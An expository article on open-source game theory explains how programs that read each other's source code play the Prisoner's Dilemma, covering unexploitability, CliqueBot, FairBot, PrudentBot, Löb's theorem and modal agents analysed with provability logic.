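# Unexploitability and optimality for agents that cooperate

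## How can two programs play a game while reading each other's code?

Open-source game theory is the study of games whose players are computer programs that can read one another's source code. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, or refusing to cooperate, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even when they play only once. Researchers call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects. They have built several unexploitable programs that also cooperate with a fair range of opponents, but have found no accepted sense in which one of them is the best.

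### The game and its source-code version

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). The payoffs here are those that Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
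|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the other player cooperates. Defecting then pays 3 and cooperating pays 2. Suppose instead that the other player defects: defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. So defection is better by one point whatever the other player does, and it costs the other player two points. Two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 each, although 2 each was available. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which means a pair of choices such that neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. (The numbers must already include everything the players care about. If defecting would damage a player's reputation, that cost belongs in the table.)

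Instead of choosing C or D directly, each player now writes and submits a program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns C or D, and the players collect the payoffs for those two actions. If X and Y are programs, X(Y) is the action X returns when its input is Y's source code, so the outcome of the game is the pair X(Y), Y(X). There is still only one round, and the programs exchange no messages. The only difference is that each action can now depend on the opponent's source code.

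A program that runs forever returns no action, so the rules of the game must either exclude such programs or assign them an action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses a small programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, also allows programs that may not halt, provided that running forever counts as a default action, such as defection.

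Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium for two players as a pair of programs such that neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. His definition also covers games with more players. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions.

The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D; Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) write each as a single instruction in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. Two CooperateBots get 2 each, but they are not a program equilibrium, since either player could submit DefectBot instead and get 3. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, because any program that replaces one of them faces a defector and gets at most 1. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium outcome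 when programs can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that the equilibrium outcomes of any game carry over in this way, because the players can always submit constant programs that play an equilibrium of the original game. To reach a new equilibrium outcome, a program has to use the code it reads.

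### A program that recognises itself

The simplest way for a program to use its opponent's code is to compare it with its own. CliqueBot cooperates if the opponent's source code matches its own character for character, and defects otherwise.

Two CliqueBots find that their texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. Suppose one player submits some other program, no matter which. The texts now differ, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and against a defector the new program gets 0 or 1. The switch has cost its author at least one point, so the pair is a program equilibrium. It even satisfies the stricter definition that Critch gives, on which every replacement must lower the payoff. (Two DefectBots fail that one. Put a CliqueBot in place of either and the payoff stays at 1.)

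Game theorists knew of this program well before Tennenholtz named the equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and a 1998 book by Rubinstein for it, along with Tennenholtz's paper. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further, although McAfee's paper came four years before Howard's. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* because it cooperates only within the clique of its own copies.

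This description doesn't explain how a program knows its own code. It receives only its opponent's, and an author cannot paste a program's full text inside that same program, because the program would then be longer than the pasted text. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, points out that the existence of a self-recognising program is therefore not trivial, and reports that Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed one explicitly, both in English and in a programming language.

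A program can compute its own source code, without receiving it from outside, if it is built from a template with a blank in it. The template reads, in effect, "Let T be the text [blank]. Put a quoted copy of T into the blank in T, and call the result S. If the opponent's code equals S, return C; otherwise return D." Filling the blank with a quoted copy of the template itself produces a complete program. When that program runs, T is the template, and S is the template with a quoted copy of itself in the blank, which is exactly the text of the running program.

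A quine is a program that reproduces its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem, from computability theory, generalizes the method. For any computable procedure that takes a program's code as an input, there is a program that carries out that procedure on its own code. A program's definition can therefore refer to the program itself without circularity. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart in arithmetic, and it supplies formulas that refer to themselves.

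CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares the programs' texts and ignores what the programs do. Suppose two players both choose CliqueBot, but one adds a comment to the code, a note for human readers that has no effect when the program runs. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect, and each player gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got with exact copies. Critch gives this example and adds that the same happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python. Players who want to cooperate would have to agree on one exact text beforehand.

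A partial remedy is to give the program a list of acceptable texts that its author has checked. Barasz and colleagues disliked this approach because all the reasoning about which opponents to trust happens outside the program, and because the program defects against any opponent its author didn't think of, even one that would have cooperated.

### From simulation to proof

The obvious way for a player to find out how its opponent will act is to run the opponent's program. Suppose a program M runs its opponent on M's own code and copies the resulting action. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. But when M plays against itself, each simulation starts another, so none ever returns an action to copy. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) gives one solution, in which the program cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent, so that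 the chain of simulations eventually stops.

Most work on unexploitable agents replaces simulation with proof. A proof can establish what a program does without running it. For example, DefectBot's only instruction returns D, so DefectBot returns D on every input. This short argument covers infinitely many possible opponents.

A program can also search for proofs. Given a formal language and a list of axioms, it can mechanically check whether a text is a valid proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell let their agents go through all strings of characters in alphabetical order, up to some maximum length, and check each one. The maximum length limits which proofs the agents can find. Ten characters are too few for a proof that DefectBot defects, but a billion are ample in any reasonable proof language.

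Barasz and colleagues drop the maximum proof length and let an agent's action depend on whether a proof of any length exists. No program can decide that in general, so their agents are, strictly speaking, formulas of arithmetic with a place for the opponent's code. X(Y) then becomes a statement, and X cooperates with Y if the statement is true and defects if it is false. Researchers use the word "agent" for both programs and formulas.

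It is not obvious that proof search avoids the regress, since two agents that each search for proofs about the other still seem to be waiting for each other. Settling such cases requires some facts about what formal theories can prove about their own proofs.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

**Peano Arithmetic**, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has rules for addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. PA proves, for example, that every number is even or odd. It can also prove things about programs, because one can code any text as a number (its Gödel number) and describe a program's run as a relation between numbers. "DefectBot returns D when it plays CliqueBot" is then a statement of arithmetic that PA proves.

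Proofs are texts too, so statements about proofs can also be written as statements of arithmetic. For any statement φ, the formula **□φ** means that φ has a proof in PA. For example, if φ is 1 + 1 = 2, then φ is about numbers and □φ is about the existence of a proof, and both are true. Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because the proof can be checked within PA. The difficulties arise in going from □φ to φ.

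A theory is **consistent** if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so PA is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1. Adding 0 = 1 to PA as an axiom would make the theory inconsistent, because PA already proves that 0 and 1 differ. Logicians write ⊥ for a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1, so the formula ¬□⊥ ("there is no proof of a falsehood") expresses the consistency of PA.

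By **Löb's theorem**, if PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then PA proves φ. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if PA proves it, then PA would also prove the hypothesis itself, and would therefore prove something false if the hypothesis is false. For agents, the theorem is useful as a way to prove φ, because □φ → φ can describe an action that an agent takes if that action is provable. FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and Löb's theorem is why two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other.

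By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, and neither can any consistent theory that extends PA with axioms a program could list. This follows from Löb's theorem with 0 = 1 substituted for φ, because "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable".

**PA+1** is PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. PA+2 is PA+1 together with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and **PA+n** is the theory after n such steps. Barasz and colleagues use DefectBot to show why an agent might need the stronger theories. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that there is *no* PA proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an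 axiom, so it can prove that no such proof exists. Similarly, if an agent defects because its search of PA's proofs has found nothing, one has to assume that PA is consistent to prove that the agent defects.

A theory is **sound** if everything it proves is true. This is a stronger requirement than consistency. If PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a theory that is consistent but not sound. It is consistent because a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. It is not sound because the added axiom is false.

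An agent that relied on this theory could be exploited. Let N be the agent that cooperates with every opponent if PA proves 0 = 1, and defects otherwise. PA does not prove 0 = 1, so N always defects. But the unsound theory proves that N cooperates, because its extra axiom is that PA proves every falsehood, including 0 = 1. An agent that cooperates whenever this theory proves that its opponent will cooperate would therefore cooperate with N and get 0, while N got 3. This can't happen with a sound theory, because if a sound theory proves that the opponent cooperates, the opponent does cooperate.

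## What does it mean for a cooperative agent to be unexploitable?

Barasz and colleagues call an agent X unexploitable if there is no opponent Y for which X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. Critch uses the same definition. This definition rules out only that outcome, so an unexploitable agent may cooperate with a cooperator, defect against a defector, or defect against a cooperator and receive a payoff of 3.

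Unexploitability can equivalently be defined in terms of payoffs. A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Here the security level is 1, because DefectBot always gets 1 or 3, and no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot. X gets less than 1 only when it cooperates and Y defects. So if neither agent randomises, X is unexploitable exactly when it gets at least its security level against every opponent. This holds for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, since cooperating with a defector is always a player's worst outcome and mutual defection the second worst.

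DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates. Unexploitability is only a minimum requirement. An agent that gets 1 from everybody meets it, even if a different agent could have gotten 2 from most of the same opponents through mutual cooperation. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019) therefore adds a second condition, that the agent sometimes achieves mutual cooperation. CliqueBot meets both conditions, although it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

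### Three wishes for an agent

Arbital's *Modal combat*, a wiki page about agents that reason by proof, lists three things one would like from a player in this game:

- **Unexploitability**, as defined above.
- **Robust cooperation**: it achieves mutual cooperation whenever that is possible.
- **Robust exploitation**: it defects against a cooperating opponent whenever that is possible.

Unexploitability depends only on the agent's own matches, so the two actions in a single match can show that X lacks it. The other two wishes apply "whenever that is possible", which has to mean possible for some agent. X has missed a chance to cooperate with Y if some other agent X′ would have reached mutual cooperation with Y. Checking this requires looking at how Y treats agents whose code differs from X's, and the answer depends on which alternatives to X one allows.

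The wishes also conflict as written, since an agent can either cooperate with CooperateBot or exploit it, but not both. The natural fix is to rank them: exploit the opponent if any agent can, otherwise reach mutual cooperation if any agent can, and otherwise accept mutual defection. These outcomes have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. An agent that fulfilled all three ranked wishes would optimise against every opponent, meaning it would get the highest payoff that any agent gets against that opponent. It would therefore be unexploitable, since DefectBot gets at least 1 against every opponent.

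The programs introduced so far each fall short somewhere. The table gives the payoff of the agent on the left:

| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

CooperateBot is exploitable because it gets 0 when its opponent defects. DefectBot and CliqueBot miss out on mutual cooperation with FairBot, and FairBot gets only 2 against CooperateBot when it could get 3 by defecting.

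### Which opponents, and which proofs?

The definition covers all opponents, so whether an agent is unexploitable depends on what counts as an opponent. If the class contained only CooperateBot and FairBot, CooperateBot would be unexploitable. JustBot is a less trivial example. It cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, and only opponents outside the class of modal agents can exploit it.

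For an agent that relies on proofs, the class of opponents also determines how trustworthy its theory must be. Let S be a theory that contains PA, and let F be the agent that cooperates with an opponent Y exactly when S proves Y(F) = C.

Suppose that every opponent is a program that halts, and that Y defects against F. Y's run on F's code is then a finite computation, and its steps can be turned into a proof in PA that Y defects. Critch uses the more general fact that PA proves the output of any computable function on any particular input. S also proves that Y defects against F. If S proved that Y cooperates as well, S would be inconsistent, because a program returns only one action. A consistent S therefore has no proof that Y cooperates, so F defects. This holds even if some of S's axioms are false.

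In the announcement of their paper, Barasz and colleagues describe a FairBot that searches for proofs up to a maximum length, and they require only that its proof system be consistent. Duclaux and colleagues assume soundness to prove that the same agent is unexploitable, which makes the proof shorter. Consistency would have been enough, since all their programs halt.

The argument fails for opponents that are arbitrary formulas of arithmetic. Suppose S is the unsound theory from the earlier example, PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Let N be the opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. N exploits F even though S is consistent.

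The step that fails is proving that N defects. Written as a program, N would search PA's proofs one by one for a proof of 0 = 1, and would cooperate if it found one. It never finds one, so it never halts, and there is no finite run from which to prove that it defects. If N instead gave up and defected after checking every text of up to a thousand characters, it would halt. S would then prove that N defects, despite S's false axiom, and F would defect against N.

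F can also be exploited by opponents that look less contrived than N. S proves that PA proves everything, so F misjudges any defector whose code makes it cooperate if PA proves a particular statement. One such opponent cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other agent cooperates with DefectBot. F doesn't cooperate with DefectBot, and PA is sound, so PA doesn't prove that F does, and the opponent defects against F. But S proves that the opponent cooperates, so F cooperates and gets 0 again.

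Any unsound theory has the same weakness. If S proves a false statement φ, then F can be exploited by the opponent that cooperates with everyone if φ is true and defects against everyone if φ is false. S proves that this opponent cooperates, but it defects because φ is false. So if the opponents include all formulas, F is unexploitable exactly when S is sound.

Programs that may run forever are an intermediate case, if running forever counts as defecting. F is then safe provided that every program S proves to halt really does halt. Logicians call this property Σ₁-soundness. It is stronger than consistency, and the theory in the example lacks it, because it proves that the search for a contradiction in PA will end. (If running forever counted as cooperating, consistency would be enough again, since every defection would then come from a finite run.)

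| Opponents that F may meet | What S needs for F to be unexploitable |
|---|---|
| Programs that always halt | S is consistent |
| Programs that may run forever, which counts as defecting | Every program that S proves to halt does halt |
| All formulas of arithmetic | S is sound |

FairBot uses PA, whose axioms are true of the whole numbers, so PA is sound and no formula can exploit FairBot. PA can't prove this, however, because even the single claim that FairBot defects against DefectBot is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove. An opponent that searches only PA's proofs will therefore never find a proof that FairBot is unexploitable, although it can find a proof that DefectBot is.

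### When the agent sees only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues also study agents that receive a belief instead of their opponent's actual code. A belief is a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. They adapt the length-limited FairBot by giving it a threshold. The agent adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches the threshold.

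This agent is exploitable even if its theory is sound. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the agent is given the belief that it faces FairBot with probability 0.9 and DefectBot with probability 0.1. It cooperates, and gets 0 if the opponent is DefectBot. Raising the threshold to 1 does not fix this, because the belief may leave out the actual opponent. The proofs also cover only what the listed programs do when they know exactly which agent they face, and the actual opponent may know less.

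In the extreme case, a player can change what its program does without changing anything the other side observes. Duclaux and colleagues say that such a player has undetectable deviations. An agent is unexploitable against such a player only if it always defects, because whenever it cooperated, the other player could have submitted a program that looked the same but defected. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of deterministic program equilibria are just the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means only mutual defection.

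### Unbeaten agents, equilibrium programs and good averages

An agent is *unbeaten* if it never earns less than its opponent. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with deterministic agents, this is the same as being unexploitable, because a player earns less than the opponent only by cooperating with a defector. The two ideas still differ, because whether an agent is unbeaten depends on comparing two people's payoffs, which need not be on the same scale. Multiplying all of Y's payoffs by ten gives Y's author no reason to act differently, but X then earns 2 and Y earns 20 when both cooperate, even though X's security level is still 1.

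The two properties also separate when agents randomise. Let X cooperate with probability p and Y, independently, with probability q. X's expected payoff is

2pq + 3(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p,

and by symmetry Y's is 1 + 2p − q. X therefore gets at least its security level, on average, when p ≤ 2q. It earns at least as much as Y when p ≤ q. And it is certain never to cooperate with a defector only when p = 0 or q = 1. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, for instance, X averages 1.2 and Y averages 1.8, and X ends up cooperating with a defector in 36% of plays. If p and q can only be 0 or 1, the three conditions coincide. (The simulating program that cooperates outright with some small probability falls short of its security level against DefectBot by exactly that probability.) Repeated games separate the properties as well, since an agent can lose an early round and still average close to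 1 over a long game.

If two deterministic programs are in a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both are unexploitable. Suppose that X and Y are such a pair and that a third program exploits X, getting 3 against it. Y must also get 3 against X, or Y's author would gain by switching to the third program. But then X gets 0, and X's author would gain by switching to DefectBot, which contradicts the assumption that X and Y are in equilibrium.

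In the other direction, two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other are always in equilibrium, because each author gets 2 and nobody can get more than 2 from an unexploitable program. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* gives an example with two different programs, FairBot and PrudentBot. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This pair is also a strong Nash equilibrium, which means that even if the two authors changed their programs together, they couldn't make one of them better off without harming the other.

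An unexploitable program need not be part of any equilibrium. Consider the program that cooperates if its opponent's text is exactly CooperateBot's and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit this program. The best reply to it is CooperateBot, which gets 2, while any other program gets at most 1. But the best reply to CooperateBot is to defect, so the first player would switch to DefectBot. No deterministic program equilibrium therefore contains the original program.

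*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* cites a theorem by Tennenholtz that, for games in general, a program equilibrium can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold them. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, it equals the security level, 1.

Once programs can randomise, some of these equilibria contain exploitable programs. Suppose one program always cooperates with a particular partner, the partner cooperates with it with probability 3/4, and each defects against every other program. The first program's expected payoff is 1.5 and its partner's is 2.25. Either author would get at most 1 by switching to a different program, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though the partner defects against the first program's cooperation a quarter of the time.

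An unexploitable agent can have a lower average payoff than an exploitable one. Suppose an agent plays nine FairBots and one DefectBot. CooperateBot, which is exploitable, averages 1.8 against these ten opponents, FairBot averages 1.9, and DefectBot, which is unexploitable, averages only 1. Against nine DefectBots and one FairBot, CooperateBot's average drops to 0.2, while DefectBot's is still 1. Choosing a program by its average therefore requires some idea of which opponents are common. Judging whether a program is unexploitable does not, but a single opponent, however rare, is enough to make it exploitable.

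## How can an unexploitable agent cooperate with agents unlike itself?

CliqueBot is unexploitable, but it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. FairBot searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. For every opponent Y,

FairBot(Y) = C if and only if □[Y(FairBot) = C].

FairBot's definition mentions FairBot, which the diagonal lemma allows. FairBot is unexploitable because PA, being sound, never proves that a defector cooperates.

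When two FairBots meet, each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem to fit that description, but Vladimir Slepnev, who described FairBot in 2010 on the web forum LessWrong, proved that they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues published his proof.

### The Löbian circle

Suppose two people independently write FairBot programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂, whose texts differ. Let A be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and B the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁. The symbol ∧ means "and".

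1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. Both follow from the definition of FairBot: FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates with it, and the same is true the other way round.
2. PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This just combines the two implications in line 1.
3. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can turn it into a proof of A alone, or of B alone, by adding a step.
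4. PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), by line 3 followed by line 2.
5. PA proves A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem, with A ∧ B in the place of φ.

Since PA is sound, A and B are both true, and the two FairBots cooperate. There is no regress, because the proof doesn't involve running either program. Each FairBot's search eventually reaches the proof, whether or not the other's search has finished.

Nothing in the argument compares the two texts, so it doesn't matter if the programs are in different languages. They need not even use the same theory. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that searches PA+1 and another that searches PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. These theories contradict each other, but both contain PA. A proof in PA is therefore a proof in either of them, so line 1 still holds and the rest follows. (The second of these FairBots is exploitable, since its theory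 is unsound, but it does cooperate here.)

Duclaux and colleagues derived the same result for a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs, and checked the derivation in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step.

### Why the FairBots don't both defect

The same argument fails for defection at line 1. If it worked, PA would prove both that the FairBots cooperate and that they defect, so PA would be inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that FairBot₁ defects. FairBot₂ defects only if PA has *no* proof that FairBot₁ cooperates. If PA is consistent, a proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation, but PA cannot prove its own consistency. So PA cannot get from "there is a proof that FairBot₁ defects" to "FairBot₂ defects".

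The asymmetry arises because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't, and it is much easier to show within a theory that a proof exists than that none does.

Critch and colleagues define an agent with the reverse design, called CUPOD for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. Their version limits proof length, but the version discussed here does not. Let E be the statement that CUPOD defects against a copy of itself. By definition E is true exactly when □E is, so PA proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem PA proves E. Two CUPODs therefore defect against each other and get 1 each, while two FairBots get 2 each, even though CUPOD looks more generous because it cooperates by default.

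CUPOD is exploitable too, by FairBot. CUPOD cooperates with FairBot only if PA has no proof that FairBot defects. PA can never prove that a statement has no proof in PA, because that would amount to proving PA's own consistency. So PA doesn't prove that CUPOD cooperates, and FairBot defects. But FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that CUPOD cooperates, so PA doesn't prove that FairBot defects either, and CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

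### Should an agent exploit CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot a fault. They quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that rational behaviour should include the capacity to exploit bad play.

An obvious objection is that an agent is right to cooperate with those who trust it blindly. Barasz and colleagues think this intuition comes from imagining CooperateBot as a person. In their counterexample, you have a cold and must decide whether to go out, which would infect your friends. If you thought only of yourself and them, you would stay at home. But the virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. You know that this is very unlikely. With suitable payoffs, you are now in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus,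 which is in the position of CooperateBot. Hardly anyone would feel obliged to infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but their point is that almost anything that doesn't predict your actions can count as a CooperateBot in some game. Their announcement of the paper mentions making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on you. They allow for two exceptions. If a virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, you might well negotiate with it. If you cared about the virus's welfare as much as your friends' health, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

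The more serious objection is that other opponents may react to how an agent treats CooperateBot. A commenter on the announcement describes a series of such opponents, which he calls pseudo tit-for-tat bots. Number 0 is CooperateBot. Each later bot simulates its opponent's match against the previous bot and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose an unexploitable agent defects against CooperateBot. Bot 1 copies the agent's move against CooperateBot, so it defects, and the agent must defect too. Bot 2 copies the agent's move against bot 1, and so on, so the agent gets 1 from every bot except CooperateBot. FairBot gets 2 from all of them, including CooperateBot. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the paper's authors, replied that he would still defect against CooperateBot unless he expected these copying bots to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thinks occur naturally. His case for exploiting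 CooperateBot therefore depends on a guess about which opponents an agent will meet.

### PrudentBot

PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent Y if Y passes two tests, and otherwise defects:

- **The cooperation test:** PA proves that Y cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **The DefectBot test:** PA+1 proves that Y defects against DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot is unexploitable, defects against CooperateBot, and cooperates both with FairBot and with itself.

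Like FairBot, it is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and PA is sound.

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. Because PA+1 is sound, it cannot prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, so CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets a payoff of 3.

FairBot passes the DefectBot test. PA+1 can prove that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. This proof is a finite text, so PA can confirm that it exists. Only the cooperation test remains, so PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. By definition, FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot exactly when there is a proof that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, so lines 2 to 5 of Slepnev's proof apply unchanged.

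PrudentBot also passes its own DefectBot test, because it would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates. Two PrudentBots are then in the same position as two FairBots, so they cooperate.

The DefectBot test needs at least PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot ran both tests in PA, FairBot would fail the DefectBot test, and so would a copy of PrudentBot. A theory stronger than PA+1 would let more opponents pass without making PrudentBot exploitable, since its safety depends only on the cooperation test.

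For example, a PrudentBot that uses PA+1 for its cooperation test and PA+2 for its DefectBot test fails the ordinary PrudentBot's DefectBot test. Proving that it defects against DefectBot requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't prove. The two PrudentBots therefore defect against each other. In the discussion of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire says that he would submit a PrudentBot that uses PA for the cooperation test and PA+N, with a large N, for the DefectBot test.

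### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both examples of modal agents. A modal agent X uses a formula about what PA can prove to choose its action against an opponent Z. The formula may mention Z's actions against X and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Every mention of an action must be inside a □, so X's choice can depend on whether PA proves that Z takes an action, but not directly on whether Z takes it.

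A modal agent's rank measures how far it relies on other agents. A rank-0 agent considers only how its opponent acts against it. A rank-1 agent may also consider how its opponent acts against rank-0 agents, and so on. Each agent can refer only to agents of lower rank, so these references never form a loop.

| Agent | Cooperates with Z if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | always | 0 |
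| **DefectBot** | never | 0 |
| **FairBot** | □[Z(FairBot) = C] | 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | □[Z(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [Z(DefectBot) = D]) | 1 |
| **JustBot** | □[Z(FairBot) = C] | 1 |

The second half of PrudentBot's formula is the DefectBot test. A proof in PA+1 is a proof in PA that can also assume that PA is consistent (¬□⊥).

FairBot and JustBot both cooperate exactly when PA proves that their opponent cooperates with FairBot, which is a third party for JustBot. Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they take the same action against every opponent, as it does for FairBot and JustBot. They prove that a modal agent always treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, because its formula refers only to their actions, and if PA proves that two statements are equivalent, it proves one whenever it proves the other.

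So no modal agent can exploit JustBot, because it would have to exploit FairBot as well. But an agent that reads its opponent's text can exploit JustBot by cooperating only when that text is exactly FairBot's. JustBot finds that this agent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates and gets 0.

It also follows that CliqueBot isn't a modal agent. CliqueBot cooperates with its exact copy but defects against a program that gives the same answers on every input and has slightly different text. No modal agent would treat the two differently.

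### Working out a match

We can work out the outcome of a match between two modal agents without searching for proofs. The method comes from Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL), whose formulas are built from □ and the ordinary logical connectives. According to Arbital's *Provability logic*, Solovay showed that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form.

We can model the match with worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each statement about the match is true or false at each world. Within a world, "and", "not" and "if" have their usual meanings, and ⊥ is always false. The only special rule is that **□φ is true at world n if φ is true at every world below n**.

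World 0 has no worlds below it, so □φ is true there for every φ. In particular, □⊥ is true there, so PA is inconsistent at world 0. At world 1 and above, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0. The DefectBot test assumes ¬□⊥, so world 0 does not affect its result. At world n, the test passes exactly when the opponent defects against DefectBot at worlds 1 to n − 1.

Every action in a modal agent's formula is inside a □, so the agent's action at each world depends only on what happens at lower worlds. One can therefore work out the actions one world at a time, starting at world 0.

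FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, because every □ statement is true there. At world 1, FairBot checks whether DefectBot cooperated at world 0. DefectBot didn't, so FairBot defects, and it defects at every higher world for the same reason.

PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 onwards. CooperateBot always passes the cooperation test, so PrudentBot's move depends on the DefectBot test. At world 0 that test has no worlds to check, and at world 1 the only candidate is world 0, which the test excludes, so CooperateBot passes at both. From world 2 onwards the test includes world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot fails.

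When FairBot meets PrudentBot, both cooperate at world 0. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every world from 1 onwards, so it always passes the DefectBot test. Each agent then cooperates at world n if the other has cooperated at all lower worlds, so both cooperate at every world.

| Agent | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | CooperateBot | C | C | C | 2 |
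| **FairBot** | DefectBot | C | D | D | 1 |
| **FairBot** | FairBot | C | C | C | 2 |
| **FairBot** | PrudentBot | C | C | C | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | CooperateBot | C | C | D | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | DefectBot | C | D | D | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | FairBot | C | C | C | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | PrudentBot | C | C | C | 2 |

The true action is the one that holds at all high enough worlds. Such an action always exists, because an agent's formula contains only finitely many □ statements, and each can change only once as the worlds go up, from true to false. For statements of this kind, PA proves exactly those that hold at every world, and PA+n proves exactly those that hold at world n and above. So if an action holds at world n and above, PA+n proves that the agent takes it, and the agent does take it because PA+n is sound. For example, PA+2 proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, but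 PA+1 doesn't.

Löb's theorem also becomes easier to understand in terms of worlds, where it is ordinary induction. If □φ → φ holds at every world but φ fails somewhere, then there is a lowest world at which φ fails. Since φ is true at all lower worlds, □φ is true at this one, and therefore φ is too, which is a contradiction.

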